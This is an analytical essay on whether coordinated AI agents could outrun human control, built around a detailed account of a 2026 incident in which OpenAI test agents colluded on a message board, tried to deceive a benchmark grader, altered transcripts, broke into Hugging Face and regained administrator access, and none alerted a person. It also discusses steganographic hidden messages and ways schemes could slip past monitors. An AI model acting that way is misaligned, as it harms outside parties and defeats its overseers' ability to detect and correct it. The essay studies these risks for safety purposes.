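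Companies don't pay today's AI agents and routinely shut them down when a task is done. But someone still has to pay for the chips they run on, and an agent that works without pay isn't necessarily loyal to its copies. Shulman's argument is about what competition would eventually select for, so it gives little reason to expect such loyalty from systems that developers trained to be useful to customers.

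Patel thinks workers pursuing their own interests would not be a problem in a company run by copies of an AI, because the copies would all share the central AI's goals. But he expects the problem of managers pursuing their own interests at shareholders' expense to get worse, because the AI managers would have complete information about the company while the human shareholders would know as little as they do now.

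### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many arguments about AI overpowering people depend on machines that are vastly more intelligent than we are. Holden Karnofsky replaces superior intelligence with numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. His argument runs:

1. Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it.
2. So when a company has built the first system that can do more or less anything a person can do remotely from a computer, the chips that trained it can run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
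3. The copies can earn money to rent more chips and find ways to use chips more efficiently, so their numbers can grow into the billions.
4. If the copies worked together against people, they could find somewhere to operate that was safe from shutdown, and build up money, allies and weapons there.
5. So they could defeat humanity even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person.

Step 2 rests on dividing the computation used in training by the computation needed to run one copy. If training took 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the same computation as training could run more than 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, which he says would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred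 to one. Chan and colleagues' estimate for one company in 2026 was far lower, at 20 million researchers, but still larger than any army.

The obvious objection to step 4 is that people could switch the servers off. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could also break into their own company's systems and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. Once they had a headquarters, they could expand it while their intentions remained unclear. He calls these examples speculative and doesn't want the argument to depend on any one of them.

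Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why this would happen for later essays. This is a legitimate way to show that the danger would be serious if it arose, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would coordinate.

Karnofsky relies heavily on this assumption in his reply to another objection, that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep one another in check. He argues that a balance of power won't help if AI systems as a whole have different goals from people and are willing to join forces, because only the total numbers and resources on each side would then matter. Suppose that five companies each run 60 million copies of their own model. If all the models turn against people together, they have 300 million copies, but if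 only one company's model does, its 60 million copies face 240 million that still work for people.

He compares the copies to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed local attacks and waits for a chance to rise together. Human revolutionaries find this hard because nobody wants to be the only one who turns up. Copies that could predict one another's choices might find it easier, but each would still have to judge correctly when to act, and copies working on different tasks would see different evidence.

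### A society instead of a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect very large numbers of AI agents to matter more than one brilliant machine. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence, and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy that his accounts helped to run.

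They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem might split into several copies, give each a part of it, let them argue, and combine the results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same.

Part of their evidence comes from a 2026 study of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by Kim and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. When these models work through a problem, they produce something like a conversation between speakers with different views who question and correct one another. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate on hard problems, so the pattern seems to contribute to their success. Developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers, not for reasoning in this way.

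The result shows that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't favour a society over a single mind, because the whole debate took place inside one model. The historical argument has a similar limit. Human brains couldn't grow much or copy themselves, so people had to become more capable by working together. An AI company can enlarge the model, run more copies, or both.

Karnofsky imagines AI systems on one side and people on the other. Evans and colleagues differ mainly in imagining mixed groups, where one person may direct many agents or one agent may serve many people, and where conflict can arise between any of them. They also use "intelligence explosion" to mean the emergence of a new social unit of thought, and say that in this sense it is already here. That claim doesn't imply that AI progress is speeding up.

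To keep such a society under control, they want institutions modelled on courts and markets. A courtroom works because it has defined roles for judge, lawyers and jury, whoever fills them, although human courts give those roles to different people. An AI system at a labour department could audit a company's hiring software, for example, and one in the judiciary could check the systems used by other branches of government. These checks work only if the auditing system will report the system it audits.

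### Drexler's case against collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since at least *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get reliable help from AI systems they don't trust by setting the systems against one another. He adapted the argument in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He proposes an arrangement like a well-run organisation, rather than one superintelligent agent. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose between the plans with AI advice, and specialised agents carry out small steps while further systems monitor them.

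Drexler argues that it is a mistake to assume that many AI systems would all band together against people. He says collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, when they communicate freely, when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, when the scheme can survive some defections, and when all of this is common knowledge. It is harder when there are many varied participants, when a single defector can ruin the scheme, when information flows only through limited channels, and when each system makes one decision knowing little about its situation. Drexler thinks developers have ordinary practical reasons to choose the arrangements that make collusion harder. For example, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a system that receives only the information it needs is easier to manage.

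Petrol prices in Germany offer some support for Drexler's list. Many filling stations there adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The algorithms apparently learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. This happened most where only two stations competed, each could see the other's prices, and they interacted daily, all of which are conditions on Drexler's list. But the stations were competitors with conflicting interests, so conflicting goals don't guarantee that AI systems won't collude.

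A common reply to Drexler is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it, whatever safeguards people had set up. He answers that this depends on the penalties and rewards for defecting. An AI critic that can expose a scheme, and is rewarded in training for doing so, has little reason to stay silent. Neither side has proved its case for systems more capable than today's. Drexler also argues only that people can design systems in ways that prevent collusion; he doesn't predict that they will. His original argument concerned systems that answer questions and have no ongoing projects of their own, while companies now run agents that work for hours with shared tools and files.

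### When every agent is a copy

Copies of one model fail Drexler's test of variety completely, and this also weakens the protection that comes from large numbers. Suppose twenty AI auditors are watching a project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a scheme. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

Now suppose all twenty are copies of one model, and the 10 per cent reflects our uncertainty about whether that model is disposed to report schemes of this kind. Then either all twenty will report the scheme or none will, so the chance that anyone reports it is still only 10 per cent, and it would be the same with a million copies. With four auditors built on four unrelated models, the chance would be about 34 per cent.

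But copies don't always behave identically, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and each copy sees a different part of the project. If those differences explain why one copy in ten reports the scheme, then the chance that at least one of twenty copies reports it is the full 88 per cent. So whether adding auditors protects people depends on whether the doubt is about the model itself or about each copy's circumstances. The shared disposition can also work in people's favour, because if developers manage to train a model that reliably reports collusion, every copy will have that trait.

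Developers can still meet some of Drexler's other conditions by restricting which copies exchange messages, withholding information that a copy doesn't need, and designing projects so that one report is enough to stop them. He would also advise against using copies to audit one another. However, the company with the best model has an incentive to use it for everything. Even systems with different names may not be independent, since developers often derive many of them from the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems related in this way may be able to reason about each other more easily.

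Giving copies different jobs might restore some of the missing conflict. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested this indirectly in GovSim, a set of simulations in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. They tried 15 models, using a single model for all the members of a community in each run. The difficulty is that taking too much now leaves less for later. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five boats can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain and the stock recovers to 50, so attempting the same catch the following month would empty the lake.

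Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of simulations. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves. Identical weights didn't make the agents act as one when each had its own catch to consider. This suggests that Drexler could get some useful rivalry from copies by giving them opposed tasks, but it doesn't show that the rivalry would survive if the copies cared about something beyond those tasks.

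Language-model agents also came into conflict when Rivera and colleagues (2024) put them in charge of eight simulated nations in a wargame. All five models they studied escalated conflicts to some degree, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions.

### Small differences and secret messages

Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate if they have learned different habits. Hammond and colleagues tested this in simulations where two AI drivers had to let an emergency vehicle pass. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules, under which drivers move to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described each scene to both. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary versions of GPT-3.5.

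Each driver would have done well among others trained like itself, and both were trying to let the vehicle through. Forty simulations is a small number, but the gap between 5 and 78 per cent is too large to be chance. A group can therefore lose its ability to coordinate if its members are trained differently, even when they start from the same model. This means specialisation makes it harder for a group to act as one, unless its members can communicate. The failure depended on neither driver telling the other which way it would go. That restriction is realistic when there are only seconds to act, but not in a project lasting weeks.

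People can read the messages AI agents send each other, so colluding agents would need some way to hide what they were saying. Motwani and colleagues (2024) studied steganography, which means concealing a message inside innocent-looking text. One model had to write a text with a hidden message that a recipient could decode, while an equally capable model watched for anything suspicious. GPT-2 never succeeded. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 16 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 per cent and GPT-4 26 per cent, all without being trained for the task.

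A success rate of 26 per cent is low for a conspiracy. If a plan needed five hidden messages, and each had an independent 26 per cent chance of getting through unnoticed, all five would succeed about once in 840 attempts. But the success rate rose markedly when the sender and recipient shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, and two copies of one model share a great deal of it. An overseer that was also a copy would have the same knowledge, so it might be good at spotting their hidden messages, but it would also share whatever disposition led them to hide the messages. An overseer built on a different model would be less likely to share that disposition, but it might miss more of the messages.

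All the models in the driving and steganography experiments are several generations old. Better communication and reasoning should help with the driving problem, so 31 failures in 40 probably overstates how badly current agents would do. The steganography scores rose with capability, so 26 per cent probably understates what current models could conceal. Both corrections suggest that coordination is easier in 2026 than it was in the experiments. It is harder to predict how newer models would change the GovSim results, because more capable agents might better understand why they should preserve the lake, or might just get better at increasing their own catch.

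### Errors and the cost of organising

Large groups also pass on mistakes. If twenty agents handle a piece of work in turn and each has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling it, about a third of the results will be wrong. Human organisations deal with this by having people check one another's work. Three independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a thousand. But if the reviewers are copies with the same blind spots, all three may miss the same one in ten. A reader made a similar objection to the imaginary company staffed entirely by copies of Ava. It applies to conspiracies as much as to engineering, because a group whose members all misjudge their situation in the same way has nobody to correct the mistake.

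The agents would also have to keep one another informed. A thousand agents can form almost 500,000 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion, so they can't all talk to one another. The usual solution is a hierarchy. If each manager supervises ten agents or ten lower managers, a million agents need six levels of management. If each manager also condenses ten reports to the length of one, the agent at the top reads ten reports' worth of text, a hundred-thousandth of what the workers wrote. Because it has the same weights as the workers, it knows how they are disposed to act, but not what they have found.

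Patel's solution is to give the top of the company far more computing power. He thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its AI chief executive, which could then examine the company's work in great detail. That might reduce the loss of information in a company willing to pay for it, but a group of agents hiding from its owners would have to get the computing power without the owners noticing.

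How much the group must coordinate depends on what it is trying to do. Building factories in secret would take constant planning, reporting and correction, all of which the agents would have to conceal. But every copy could start out with a habit of never reporting another copy's misconduct, which would require no messages or managers.

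## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated against the company's wishes and attacked Hugging Face, another company. Until then, most evidence on whether AI systems would do this came from small simulations. Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the three investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

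### From a security test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some came across one another. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face's security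 team had to mount an emergency response, but the attack did no major damage.

The table combines the two reports' timelines. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents leave one another notes and reach the internet without permission | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym use an improvised message board | An alert leads staff to the board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
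| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes a shared internal service | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service and rebuild it, which erases the board |
| 7 July | New agents start work | OpenAI restarts its security tests |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | |
| 10 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face accounts | |
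| 11 July | Hundreds join the attack, and by about 16:00 they can run commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents stop running at once | |
| 13 July | | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Other agents gain further access to OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
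| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI discovered its role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with the attack.

The agents moved much faster than the people. They were running commands on Hugging Face's servers about 65 hours after the first message on the board, while the alert that led OpenAI to them came after ten and a half days. One person spending ten seconds on each message would need 24 working days to read 70,000 of them, so nobody could have followed the whole exchange as it happened.

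But the difference in speed explains only part of the delay. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board six weeks before this one existed, and in June staff traced an alert to another board and let the test continue. OpenAI had weeks to work out what was happening, compared with minutes in the flash crash of 2010, but according to its report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Staff began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July.

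It is also unclear whether anyone deliberately stopped the main attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut down most of the agents on 12 July, because so many stopped together, but they could not identify the process.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became the main organiser. It set up several projects to look for a way to pass, and while it was active it sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents, and 9 had received work that led back to this one. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work among participants.

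The group also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a plan. When one agent's teammate went silent, the agent checked how the group had handled this before. It then announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected, and the teammate later thanked it.

These rules often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, and others overwrote shared work they had been asked to leave alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were. Even then, one of them seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents were coordinating, but they were far from acting as a single mind.

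More surprisingly, some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the rest. The group needed volunteers for experiments that could end an agent's run or ruin its task. Large human groups struggle to find such volunteers, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the work to others. Many volunteers had little to lose because they were nearly out of budget or thought the grader would fail them anyway. A better test of loyalty was an agent with a very large budget left, which hesitated but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Another promised to take part, tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, and gave in under pressure.

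### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of starting the board, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task. But under their instructions, they would fail if they obtained it by anything other than the intended method. They concluded from a paper about the benchmark that an automated grader would check their transcripts for this. They then spent days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

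Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents or the group. The grader was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

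OpenAI's report gives a different motive, saying that the agents tried to find or steal solutions. Platformer initially gave the same motive in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, and corrected it after the independent investigation. Both motives were clearly present, but if the agents could already produce any flag, stealing answers can't have been their only motive. The independent account is more convincing because it explains why they kept going.

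The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so none could report back to the others. Hundreds of copies acted on the same wrong assumption for days, a weakness one would expect in a group whose members think alike.

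The agents also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the grader but very little about deceiving people.

### Why no agent told a person

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person. They found three to six that considered it and none that did it.

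Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents on the board had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting someone. The probability that none would do so is

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 170,000.

So either each agent's chance was far below 1 per cent, or the agents had a common reason for staying silent. A common reason is likely, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, and none of those alerted anyone either.

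The agents stayed silent even though many of them recognized that the attack was not part of the test. They wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger. But those that raised objections did so only with the group. Some also saw no easy way to contact a person, so a few might have used a reporting channel if they had been given one.

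The agents on the board were also not a random sample. They were at most about 6 per cent of those OpenAI launched, and most had gone looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this may have made them more willing to follow their peers and less likely to report them. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what a typical agent would do.

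Most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The agents were similar, dealt with each other repeatedly and could see what the others were doing. A single report might have ended the scheme, and the large number of agents should have made a report more likely, but it did not. This is evidence against relying only on the number of agents for protection. It does not refute Drexler's claim that people can design systems to resist collusion, because OpenAI had not designed this system to resist it and had only tried to keep the agents apart.

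### How far the case supports the larger claim

The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale when nobody has asked them to. Wijk and colleagues believe the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. In some training runs, agents had also shared information through improvised channels, and the training had rewarded them for it.

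Nothing in the attack required superhuman intelligence. OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour with that of human attackers, and the agents made mistakes that a careful person might have avoided, such as confidently but wrongly predicting when their systems would restart.

The group also had no lasting aim of its own. Its members wanted to pass a test, and its main organiser seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful for passing it. Despite this short-term aim, 66 of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified showed a broader interest in acquiring shared systems or login credentials, which would be useful for almost any goal.

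Human control failed, but only temporarily. For days OpenAI neither noticed nor understood what its agents were doing. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and two days later it stopped training and running the model behind most of the attack.

The least certain part concerns OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July, agents running a different research model had found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and rebuilt the affected cluster, but 80,000 Hours points out that nobody has independently investigated this episode. The episode shows that one group of agents can leave behind work that helps a later group, even if neither has a long-term plan.

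The investigation of the earlier attack also had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

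### The dispute over what it means

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the attack a major warning. In a post quoted by Platformer, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of similar size could lead agents to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do this within six months.

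Her 50 per cent is an impression of how far the attack went, not a probability. The attack was much larger than earlier incidents and its agents cooperated far more, but they made much less progress towards pursuing a long-term aim or seriously trying to hide from people. If those steps are harder, the remaining half could take much longer than the first. However, the agents avoided detection for more than a week without trying very hard to hide from OpenAI's staff, so a group that did try might need less skill than expected.

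Anthropic's Jack Clark, also quoted by Platformer, worries that AI systems are better than people at coordinating and much faster. The board's rapid growth supports his point about speed, but the 40-second vote and the accidental impersonation make his point about coordination look premature.

Anderson draws four lessons from this incident and two others:

1. Agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.
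2. When one copy goes wrong in a particular situation, many others are likely to go wrong in the same way.
3. Groups of rogue agents will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members had.
4. Training agents to cooperate can encourage collusion, while training them to compete can encourage conflict.

The Hugging Face case supports the second lesson best, because over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. It supports the first less strongly, because the agents were already trying to cheat before they met. Anderson also cites an Anthropic result in which coordinated agents found about as many security flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He thinks coordination matters more in real attacks, where one discovery leads to another.

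He admits that the evidence for the third lesson is mixed, because this group kept to an unambitious goal. On the fourth, he describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents conflicting instructions about the same software project, and they sabotaged one another. The agents at OpenAI had compatible goals, since one agent could pass without making another fail. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that agents with opposed tasks would work together.

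OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

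This is reassuring about ordinary use, although a hundredth of 700 attackers would still be seven. It is less reassuring about AI laboratories, which routinely test their most capable models with safeguards removed. Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Anthropic found three intrusions into real companies in 141,006 runs it reviewed. The rates differ so widely that the design of the test must matter a great deal, as OpenAI says.

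A sceptic can accept all these facts and still deny that they are strong evidence about AI escaping control. In July, before the detailed reports came out, Fortune (2026) argued that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee's claim is still plausible, but Fortune's is not, because the agents' own reasoning shows that many knew they were going beyond their task.

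A stronger sceptical argument is that the attack was mainly a security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes this argument, citing gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI found agents in control of one of its internal services on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. If it had not restarted them, the attack would not have happened that month. This is a good reason to doubt that the agents were too powerful to contain, but it does not explain why nearly all the agents on the board joined in once the attack had begun.

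## Whether speed and coordination would defeat human control

Noticing what AI systems do, understanding it, deciding about it and stopping it all take time. When these steps follow one another, their times add up, and people keep control only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping < time until the damage is irreversible.

Suppose a company takes one day to notice a problem, five to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to act. A nine-day response is fast enough if the damage takes a month, but not if it takes three days. A faster off switch would save at most one day. A rule requiring shutdown at the first sign of trouble would cut the response to two days. Stock exchanges halt trading on this principle and accept that some halts will be unnecessary.

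### How each step can fail

Schemes get harder to notice mainly because AI systems take so many actions. If two million copies of a model, roughly the number estimated earlier for one company, each took one action an hour that could matter, they would take 48 million a day. Checking them all, at a minute each, would take 100,000 people working eight-hour days. A hundred people could check one action in a thousand at random. They would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing some part of a scheme that takes 1,000 actions, but only a 1 per cent chance if it takes ten. Systems that coordinate could also divide a scheme so that each part looks harmless. People outside the company would see even less because companies first use new systems internally, as Chan and colleagues point out.

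People already understand little about how these systems work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, reports that Amodei admitted researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Rapid development makes this worse. If researchers need six months to study a model and the company builds a new one every two months, three newer models will exist by the time they finish. Coordination makes control harder too, because a group can behave in ways that none of its members does alone.

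Governments and companies are slow to decide for different reasons. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A company's board can act faster than a legislature, but it has to accept the losses from stopping its systems. If systems from several companies are involved, each board may wait for the others. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their responses in advance, and suggest that AI could help them work faster.

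To stop a group of AI systems, people may have to shut down every copy, because a surviving copy might restart the others. If the group runs at 1,000 sites, and the operators of each site independently have a 99.9 per cent chance of shutting it down, the chance that they all succeed is only 37 per cent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that was as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He gave no calculation to support this.

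### Five premises

The argument that speed and coordination would defeat human control needs all of these to be true:

1. The systems are capable enough to escape or resist correction.
2. Many of them share an aim that their operators did not give them.
3. They can coordinate in pursuit of it.
4. Events outrun the human response.
5. Neither AI overseers nor the systems' physical dependence on people makes up the difference.

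Critics of the first premise can point out that AI systems remain unreliable. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Small failures also add up, so a plan with 50 steps, each 98 per cent likely to succeed, works only 36 per cent of the time. But if the systems can retry each failed step once, the plan works 98 per cent of the time. Unreliability therefore protects people mostly when they notice the failures or when a failed step rules out another attempt.

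The second premise is harder to support from the record. Today's agents take most of their aims from their current task, and the group in July 2026 had no purpose that outlasted its test. Amodei describes that group as "a fanatically devoted collective", which fits its members' sacrifices better than their aim. Chan and colleagues suggest that an aim could last longer if misaligned systems that help build their successors "poison" the process, for example by altering training data so that the next model inherits their aim. They present this as a possibility, and cite the July attack only as an example of systems escaping containment.

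Drexler responds to the third premise by arguing that designers can make collusion difficult. But a single company that ignored his advice might cause a disaster.

One objection to the fourth premise is that physical work is slow. Building factories or weapons takes months, but this gives people more time to intervene only if some of the early steps reveal the danger. If a plan takes two years but looks like ordinary business until the last three days, people have three days to respond.

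### AI overseers and the off switch

The fifth premise concerns the two main defences. AI overseers can read agents' messages to each other as fast as the agents write them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used its own systems to find more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its internal networks, which suggests that the tools are useful but also that the networks had many weaknesses.

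Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say recent systems have become harder to oversee. A weaker model that people trust may not understand what the stronger model it oversees is doing, and a copy of the stronger model used as the overseer may share its faults.

False alarms are another problem. If an overseer wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, the 48 million daily actions produce 48,000 false alarms. Even if ten actions are harmful and the overseer catches them all, only about one alarm in 4,800 is real. Someone has to separate the real alarms from the false ones, and if the company gives that job to AI as well, its control depends on another model's judgement.

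Even a weak overseer can make a long scheme risky. If it has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each of 20 steps, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. People then have to notice that alarm among the others and act on it. But if the overseer has a blind spot that covers all 20 steps, it will catch none.

AI systems also depend on chips, electricity, cooling and people to maintain the equipment. This dependence gives people a strong defence as long as the systems run in known data centres. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments and data centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads. They also propose running some tests on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection.

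However, people who are able to turn off the power may not be willing to do it. If hospitals and banks come to rely on a model, a shutdown will hurt people at once, while the danger of leaving it on may still look doubtful. A group of AI systems that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep those people alive and working, but that wouldn't make it obey them. Its dependence on people might also shrink, because AI could speed up the development of robots that automate chip production, as Chan and colleagues note.

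### Multiplying the premises

If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent.

Someone can therefore find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. If the probability of each premise drops from 90 to 60 per cent, the probability of the conclusion drops from 59 to 8 per cent.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, causing an existential catastrophe. He divided the question into six premises.

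| Carlsmith's premise, in brief | Probability if the earlier ones are true |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
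| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates gives about 5 per cent. Raising the two 40 per cent estimates to 60 would more than double the result, to about 12 per cent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent. His figures date from before GPT-4, so they are more useful now as an example of the method than as a forecast.

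Carlsmith could multiply his probabilities without assuming independence because each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true. It is a mistake to judge each premise separately and then multiply, because the premises may have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that training is much worse at producing the intended aims than developers believe. If it is, each of the five premises has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 65 per cent chance. Each premise then has an 80 per cent chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 33 per cent, but the chance that all five are true is 44 per cent.

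The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. The progress that makes AI systems capable enough for premise 1 might also make AI overseers good enough that premise 5 is false. Without knowing how the premises are related, we can say only that the conclusion's probability is between zero and 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the premises are always true or false together, and zero if they are never all true at once.

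The argument also covers only one way of losing control. A single very capable system might escape without any partners, or a small group of people might use AI to seize power, which Chan and colleagues treat as a separate danger. If the coordinated route has a 33 per cent chance and two independent routes have 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one is about 46 per cent. Repeated attempts also raise the overall probability. If a group of systems had a 2 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 33 per cent. All these inputs are invented, and the examples mainly show that a low probability for one chain of events doesn't establish a low probability for the outcome.

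### AI as normal technology

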